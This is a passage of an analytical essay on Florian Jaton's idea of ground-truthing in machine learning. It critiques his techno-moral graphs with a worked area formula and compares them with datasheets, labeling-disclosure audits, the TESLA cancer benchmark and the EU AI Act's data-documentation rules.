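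Jaton explains this in terms of means and ends. Drivers usually treat a car as a way of getting somewhere. A driver who feels a scruple may start to think about car workers in northern France and seabirds caught in oil spills, and for a while pay attention to the car itself. A developer can have the same experience with a dataset, a measure of accuracy or a crowdsourcing company. Looking into these scruples brings in other people and their concerns, so Jaton follows the French philosopher Émilie Hache in holding that nobody can be moral alone. Some workplaces encourage such doubt and others stifle it. Jaton accuses no one of negligence, but suspects that many machine-learning projects, under pressure to innovate and publish, are not especially moral in this sense.

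The two approaches are less opposed than the contrast with Kant suggests. Hesitation gets people to stop and investigate, but it does not determine what they should conclude. The driver who has thought about the seabirds has been moral in Jaton's sense whether or not they sell the car. To argue that one decision was better, we need some standard, and the principles that moralists defend are an obvious source. Jaton calls the approach based on principles "certainly important" but insufficient, and looks for devices and habits to support it.

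Jaton sorts the choices along three axes, which the saliency project can illustrate.

- *Problematization* is the work of turning a situation into a problem that a computer could solve. The saliency team had to decide whether its algorithm should find one object in a picture or several things of different importance.
- *Databasing* is collecting, cleaning and preparing the data. The team left out pictures of famous basketball players.
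- *Labeling* covers defining, organising and paying for the answers. The team asked crowdworkers for rectangles instead of outlines.

These activities affect one another and have no fixed order. A team may start from the labels it can afford and define the problem to suit them. The examples also show that Jaton's definition is loose. The team chose rectangles mostly for quality and cost, and it is unclear whether doubts about such things are moral scruples or ordinary engineering.

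### A techno-moral graph in numbers

Jaton proposes to chart these hesitations in a *techno-moral graph* with three axes. Each doubt that a project explored and documented counts as one point on its axis. Joining the three scores makes a triangle, and Jaton says a larger surface means more morality. The idea resembles the sociotechnical graphs that Bruno Latour, Philippe Mauguin and Geneviève Teil introduced in 1992 to compare many narratives at a glance. Jaton draws graphs for three imaginary projects but gives no formula for the surface, so the calculation below is an illustration, not Jaton's own.

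Let P, D and L be the number of documented doubts about the problem, the data and the labels. If the axes are equally spaced, any two of them meet at 120 degrees. The part of the triangle between the first two axes has an area of ½ × P × D × sin 120°, which equals (√3/4)PD. Adding the other two parts gives

area = (√3/4)(PD + DL + LP).

| Invented project | P | D | L | Total doubts | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
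| Doubts spread evenly | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 5.2 |
| All doubts about the problem | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| One doubt on each axis | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.3 |
| First project, every doubt logged twice | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 20.8 |

The team that explored six doubts about the problem gets no credit because its graph is a line, so it scores below a team that recorded half as many doubts. Yet its members may have spent months asking whether anyone should build the system, which is arguably the most important question. The last row is worse, since a team can quadruple its area by writing everything down twice.

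Part of this problem comes from measuring area. Jaton could instead publish the three counts or their sum, which would be six for each of the first two projects. But logging every doubt twice would still double the total, however the graph is drawn.

### Inflated counts, harmful projects and absent people

Jaton partly anticipates the problem of inflated counts. He says the graph has no value by itself and only makes sense if it points to documents that people can consult. Someone has to read them to find out whether the doubts were serious. This is a fair reply, but it leaves the surface with little use, because a regulator comparing fifty projects would want the graph precisely to avoid reading fifty files. Jaton also hopes the graphs might serve as a basis for later evaluations, and a developer who expects to be evaluated on them has a reason to split one doubt into three.

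A scrupulous project can also do harm. If the developers of the hospital algorithm had documented ten doubts about using cost as a stand-in for illness, and then used it anyway, they would have a large score for labeling, but Black patients would be no better off. Another team might choose a good measure of health straight away and record no doubts. Jaton has no direct answer to this. At most, the documents could show that the first team knew of an alternative, which would help anyone trying to establish fault. The graph does not measure how good an algorithm is, though calling its surface "morality" suggests that it does.

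The objection I find most serious is about who gets to hesitate.

Jaton describes a moment when developers' "expert hands may shiver". Labelers also have doubts, which often show up as disagreement. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), who reviewed research on data annotation from 2020 to 2025, object that machine learning treats such disagreement as "technical noise". Liu and colleagues did something similar when they discarded pictures on which their three labelers' rectangles differed too much. The labelers' disagreement would count on a techno-moral graph only if the developers chose to investigate and record it.

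People whom an algorithm affects may have no part in making it. *Studying Up Machine Learning Data* (2021) urges researchers to study labor conditions and institutions "instead of looking for biases", because these determine whose view of the world gets into a dataset. A crowdworker paid by the task usually lacks the time and standing that a developer may have to stop a project over a scruple.

Jaton replies that others should join the inquiry. The article praises institutions that invite "lay actors" to investigate algorithms alongside computer scientists. But its examples are organisations that gave researchers access, including the laboratory where Jaton worked, and none involves defendants, patients or borrowers helping to choose a target. *Ethical, political and epistemic implications of machine learning (mis)information classification*, by Domínguez Hernández, Owen and colleagues, offers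 a real case of joint inquiry, in which social scientists and data scientists examined developers' assumptions about which sources of "truth" to trust when building misinformation detectors. That group was wider than a team of programmers, but it was still made up of academics.

Jaton calls the graphs "quite speculative", concedes that they may seem "fussy, even bureaucratic", and says that someone still needs to test them. Requiring them would mean employing "dedicated moral secretaries" to keep the records. Five years after the article appeared, no published project appears to include such a graph, and no critic appears to have examined the idea in detail.

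Jaton's ground-truth thesis has had wider influence than his article on moralism. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, draw on his book and several of his other articles, but not on that one. They ask dataset makers to explain how other choices could have changed the results and, where possible, to build more than one ground truth and compare them. Some may object that this is too much work. They agree that it takes work, but say that people need it to use a dataset properly.

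In one of their examples, a model sorted images of the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain with 74 per cent accuracy. The investigators then assigned the same pixels to five broader types and trained a new model, which reached 92 per cent. Neither ground truth is the correct one. People choosing a landing site for a rover have to decide whether they need the finer distinctions or the higher accuracy, and they can use the two figures to do so. A techno-moral graph would record this comparison as a single doubt about labeling.

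## What the thesis adds to dataset documentation and dataset critique

Three years before Jaton proposed techno-moral graphs, machine-learning researchers had proposed a form for recording choices about data. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) suggested that every dataset come with a document modelled on the sheet that comes with each electronic component, which lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses.

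Their questions fall into seven groups: motivation, composition, collection, processing and labeling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. The makers explain who paid for the dataset and what task they had in mind. They describe how they chose their sample, whether they removed anything, who collected the data and how much the collectors were paid. If the data concern people, the makers state whether those people knew about the collection and consented to it. They also list any tasks the dataset should not be used for. A datasheet for the saliency project would probably have settled whether the team hired thirty crowdworkers or three hundred.

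Gebru and colleagues want dataset makers to read the questions before collecting data, while they can still change their plans. This is close to Jaton's idea of morality as hesitation, and it is why they oppose automating the form. They spent about a year refining it, partly with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions when these were grouped in one section, so Gebru and colleagues spread them across the other sections. On lawyers' advice, they also replaced direct questions about legal compliance with factual ones. The published form therefore partly reflects what companies were willing to answer.

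### What researchers report about their labels

Geiger, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Garbage In, Garbage Out?*, measured how much authors disclose without such a form. They examined 164 papers, mostly preprints, found by searching for work that trains programs to classify tweets. Five students independently answered the same questions about each paper, and at least two team members later rechecked every answer. In 74 of the papers, the authors had obtained new labels from people.

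| Detail about the labeling | Papers that gave it |
|---|---|
| Who did it | 56 of 74 |
| How many people did it | 41 of 74 |
| Formal definitions or examples for labelers | 32 of 74 |
| Training with feedback | 11 of 74 |
| A link to the labeled data | 8 of 74 |
| Crowdworkers' pay | 0 of 11 |

A reader of 18 of the papers about tweets could not tell who had decided the right answers. Such papers are not typical of machine learning, and authors who omit a detail may still have done careful work.

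A larger audit suggests that reporting has improved unevenly. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract similar details about 2,667 labeling tasks from 1,603 papers on language processing, published between 2018 and 2025. Authors explained how they had recruited labelers for 90 per cent of the tasks, but mentioned training for only 19 per cent and released their guidelines for 34 per cent. In 2022 the field's main conferences introduced a checklist covering these details. Reporting was already improving, and it improved more slowly afterwards. The audit cannot show why, but the checklist produced no substantial immediate gain.

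The audit also illustrates Jaton's thesis. To test the language model, the team needed its own ground truth, so it selected 61 papers for people to read. It dropped 20 because the readers could not agree on how many labeling tasks a paper contained, or because a paper seemed to contain more than three. The model matched the agreed answers about as often as two people matched each other, but this comparison covered only the papers that were easier to interpret. Liu and colleagues had discarded difficult pictures in much the same way.

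### Rejected alternatives and evaluation data

Ground-truthing in Jaton's sense starts with the choice of problem, before any dataset exists. A datasheet states the dataset's purpose, but the questions Gebru and colleagues propose include none about which other problems the makers considered, or which labels they rejected and why. The developers of the hospital algorithm could have filled in a datasheet accurately, with cost of care as the target, without mentioning that they might have predicted illness instead.

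Dataset makers seldom mention the alternatives they rejected. Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, checked the download pages of 100 popular datasets on four websites. Thirty-nine pages described how the makers had sampled, cleaned or labeled the data, and only two described an alternative method. Some of the missing details may appear in accompanying papers. The design of the websites also made a difference. All the pages on two of them gave licence terms, compared with about half on Hugging Face. Makers might well describe more rejected alternatives if a website prompted them to.

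Högberg and colleagues illustrate what can get lost with a widely used dataset that sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous. The labels come from a field guide, and the makers put mushrooms of unknown edibility in the poisonous class without keeping a record of which ones they were. This is a sensible precaution for people picking mushrooms, but it means that an algorithm being tested may be marked wrong for correctly recognising a harmless one. In another of their examples, undocumented processing had made a set of public MRI scans artificially easy to work with, and a model's performance fell by 47 per cent on newly collected scans.

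The call for a record of alternatives also appears outside sociology. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that a datasheet explain why someone filled gaps in a table with the most common value instead of deleting the incomplete entries. Jaton extends the same demand from data cleaning to the choice of problem.

Jaton also emphasises evaluation. In *How to Build Less Biased Algorithms*, a reply to Jaton's essay in Issues in Science and Technology, a visual studies scholar who works with medical AI researchers observes that critics mostly discuss biased training data. The scholar credits Jaton with showing that human choices also shape the data used to measure success, so a reported accuracy is not an objective measure of how an algorithm will perform in the world. The point was not new to people who write documentation, since Gebru and colleagues had intended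 datasheets for both training and evaluation data. In practice, though, evaluation gets less attention. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that authors consistently gave fewer details when people had judged a model's outputs than when people had labelled a new dataset.

### Power, labour and consent

Critical dataset studies is broader than Jaton's work and covers the history, labour, politics and effects of datasets. One example is Denton and colleagues' history of ImageNet (2021). As Högberg and colleagues summarise it, about 49,000 workers in 167 countries checked whether pictures showed a given thing, and the makers kept a picture if enough workers agreed. The makers assumed that people from very different places would interpret the pictures in the same way.

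*Do Datasets Have Politics?* (2021) reports a study of 114 publications that introduced computer-vision datasets. The dataset creators tended to value efficiency over care, and work on models over work on data. Orr and Crawford (2024), in *The social construction of datasets*, interviewed people who make datasets and found that they had limited resources, relied on shortcuts and were ambivalent about who should be responsible for the datasets.

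Jaton agrees with these researchers about how datasets come about. They differ mainly in where their research starts. Jaton joined a team of developers, whereas Miceli's *Whose Truth?* (2022) examines the outsourcing companies where people label data under insecure conditions and constant surveillance. An account that starts with these workers is more likely to explain why few of them can object to an instruction. Consent is not central to Jaton's work either, although it is a standard subject in a datasheet. Jaton relies on other people's evidence about harm. The two projects Jaton studied most closely, a saliency detector and a cancer benchmark, show more about how choices enter a dataset than about who suffers from them.

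Similar conclusions are not evidence of influence, but Jaton clearly drew on Edward Kang. Kang's *Ground Truth Tracings (GTT)* (2023) began with the industry that builds programs to evaluate people's voices, and responded to a growing division between technical and social research on AI. Jaton adopted Kang's term for his own 2023 study of a cancer benchmark, which he described as a practical application of ground-truth tracing.

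### The TESLA benchmark

The benchmark came from the Tumor Neoantigen Selection Alliance (TESLA). *Neoantigens* are fragments of mutated protein that appear on tumour cells but not on healthy ones. Researchers hope to treat cancer by directing a patient's T-cells, a type of immune cell, against these fragments. Only some neoantigens provoke an immune response, and they generally differ from patient to patient, so researchers use algorithms to predict them from genetic sequences.

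By 2016 many groups had such an algorithm, but each could test it only on its own data. In *Groundwork for AI*, Jaton (2023) used published work and interviews with twelve participants to reconstruct how the field got a shared test. The Parker Institute for Cancer Immunotherapy, which the technology billionaire Sean Parker had just founded with 240 million dollars, organised it. Jaton argues that the new institute had a strategic as well as a scientific interest, because owning the benchmark would make it hard to bypass in a field of older and more prestigious cancer centres.

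The project turned the work into a competition with five steps.

1. The organisers gave 28 teams genetic sequences from nine patients with melanoma or lung cancer.
2. The teams had six weeks to run their algorithms and return a ranked list of candidates. Three did not finish.
3. The organisers chose 608 candidates and tested them in laboratories.
4. They ranked the teams by how many of their candidates passed.
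5. They published a joint article and released the dataset in November 2020.

The third step determined what would count as true. Some teams had proposed 50 candidates and others as many as 100,000, far too many to test. Where possible, the organisers therefore kept each team's top five and the candidates that appeared most often in the teams' top 50. Thirty-seven candidates passed the tests, which took about six months and cost 5 to 10 million dollars, or roughly 8,000 to 16,000 dollars per candidate.

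Some participants complained that the organisers had left out promising candidates because too few other teams had listed them. Untested candidates have no label, so a later algorithm gets no credit for finding a real target that the algorithms of 2017 ranked low.

Doubts about the tests arose soon after the release. The tests measured how patients' existing T-cells reacted, but T-cells in advanced tumours often work badly, so the tests could have missed real targets. One participant also told Jaton that a neoantigen can pass the tests and still be a poor target for treatment. Researchers kept using the benchmark anyway, and no rule was needed to make them. It was the most comprehensive one available, replacing it would have meant repeating the expensive tests, and no standard test yet took account of the new findings.

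A good datasheet would have recorded much of this, including the funder, the patients' consent, the selection rule and the laboratory methods. Its makers could have updated it when the doubts arose. It would probably have omitted the participants' complaints and the institute's ambitions. Jaton had to interview people to learn why they relied on the dataset after they knew its limits, which a datasheet could not have explained.

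Some of Jaton's conclusions go beyond the evidence. Jaton argues that the benchmark tends to "stifle" findings that contradict it, and asks whether researchers might play down awkward results to protect it. But the article gives no example of anyone playing down results, and the participant it quotes at greatest length discusses the problems openly. Jaton also writes that "every algorithm emanates from at least one specific ground-truth dataset", a stronger claim than the book makes.

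Högberg and colleagues cite the TESLA study and take their definition of ground truth from Jaton. They propose the term *situated reliability* for the idea that a dataset is reliable only for particular uses and settings. They would add questions to datasheets about the conditions a new setting must meet before anyone reuses the data there. For TESLA, the answer could be that the benchmark is suitable for comparing algorithms on one laboratory definition of an immune response, but does not show which targets will help patients.

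### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act makes part of this record compulsory. Providers of high-risk systems must have procedures for their training, validation and testing data that cover design choices, the origin of the data, labeling and cleaning, and assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. They must also look for gaps and for biases that could lead to discrimination. The annex on technical documentation mentions datasheets by name and requires reasons for the main design choices. Under such rules, the developers of the hospital algorithm would have had to write down their assumption that cost was a measure of need.

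The act does not expressly require providers to record the targets they rejected, what labelers earned or whether anyone objected. The technical documentation is meant for regulators, so the people a system affects may never see it. The Commission has proposed postponing the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Providers of general-purpose models must also publish a summary of their training content. This requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply. The summary lists the main sources, such as public datasets, scraped websites and data from users, which is useful to a publisher who wants to know whether a company used its articles. But providers do not have to include who rated the model's answers or what instructions the raters followed.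 The summary also does not cover data used only for evaluation, which Jaton considers just as important as training data. Providers describe their evaluations in other documents, which regulators can request.

### Writing the description together

Jaton proposes that social scientists and computer scientists describe ground-truthing together, as a regular part of professional life. The essay in Issues in Science and Technology presents this as a way to make algorithms more accountable. The scholar who replied to it agrees, and adds that computer scientists often make decisions about ground-truthing for practical reasons and on unstated assumptions. This is the best argument for involving an outsider, since developers filling in a form cannot report an alternative that never occurred to them.

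Jaton's method is hard to apply widely because it takes so much time. He spent more than two years in one laboratory, whereas the NeurIPS conference accepted 497 papers in its datasets and benchmarks track in 2025 alone. NeurIPS instead requires authors to supply a machine-readable description in a standard format, and *Croissant Baker* (2026) reports that 426 of the papers had a description that a program could retrieve. Such a rule takes little effort and people mostly follow it, but the descriptions may have little effect. Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025), in *Datasheets Aren't Enough*, argue that authors often give vague answers, reviewers lack the time to assess them and users seldom consult datasheets.

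They propose scoring datasets against a fixed list of criteria, partly with language models. This would reduce the work for reviewers, but it gives up the slow reflection that Gebru and colleagues wanted. A program can check whether a team reported how often its labelers agreed, but it would have more trouble detecting that the team had asked the labelers the wrong question.

Not every joint description has to take years. Twelve interviews require few resources compared with the laboratory tests for TESLA, and many research groups depend on that benchmark. It would make sense to reserve such studies for datasets that many people rely on and systems used to make serious decisions about people, and to use forms for the rest.

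Confidentiality is harder to deal with. Gebru and colleagues warn that even a datasheet can reveal proprietary information or create legal risks. A joint account would reveal more, especially if it included staff objections. A social scientist who depends on a company for access may feel pressure to leave those objections out. Public institutions may be more open. Girard-Chanudet's *The algorithmic Arc of Work*, part of the 2026 conference panel that Jaton co-convenes, presents fieldwork from France's Supreme Court and Ministry of Justice that follows the making of ground truths from defining categories to labeling. Tempini and colleagues ask the panel's contributors for new theories and methods "rather than purely diagnostic critique".

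It is still unknown whether joint descriptions would change what developers do. Jaton's essay gives no example of a team that chose a different problem or label because it had worked on such a description.
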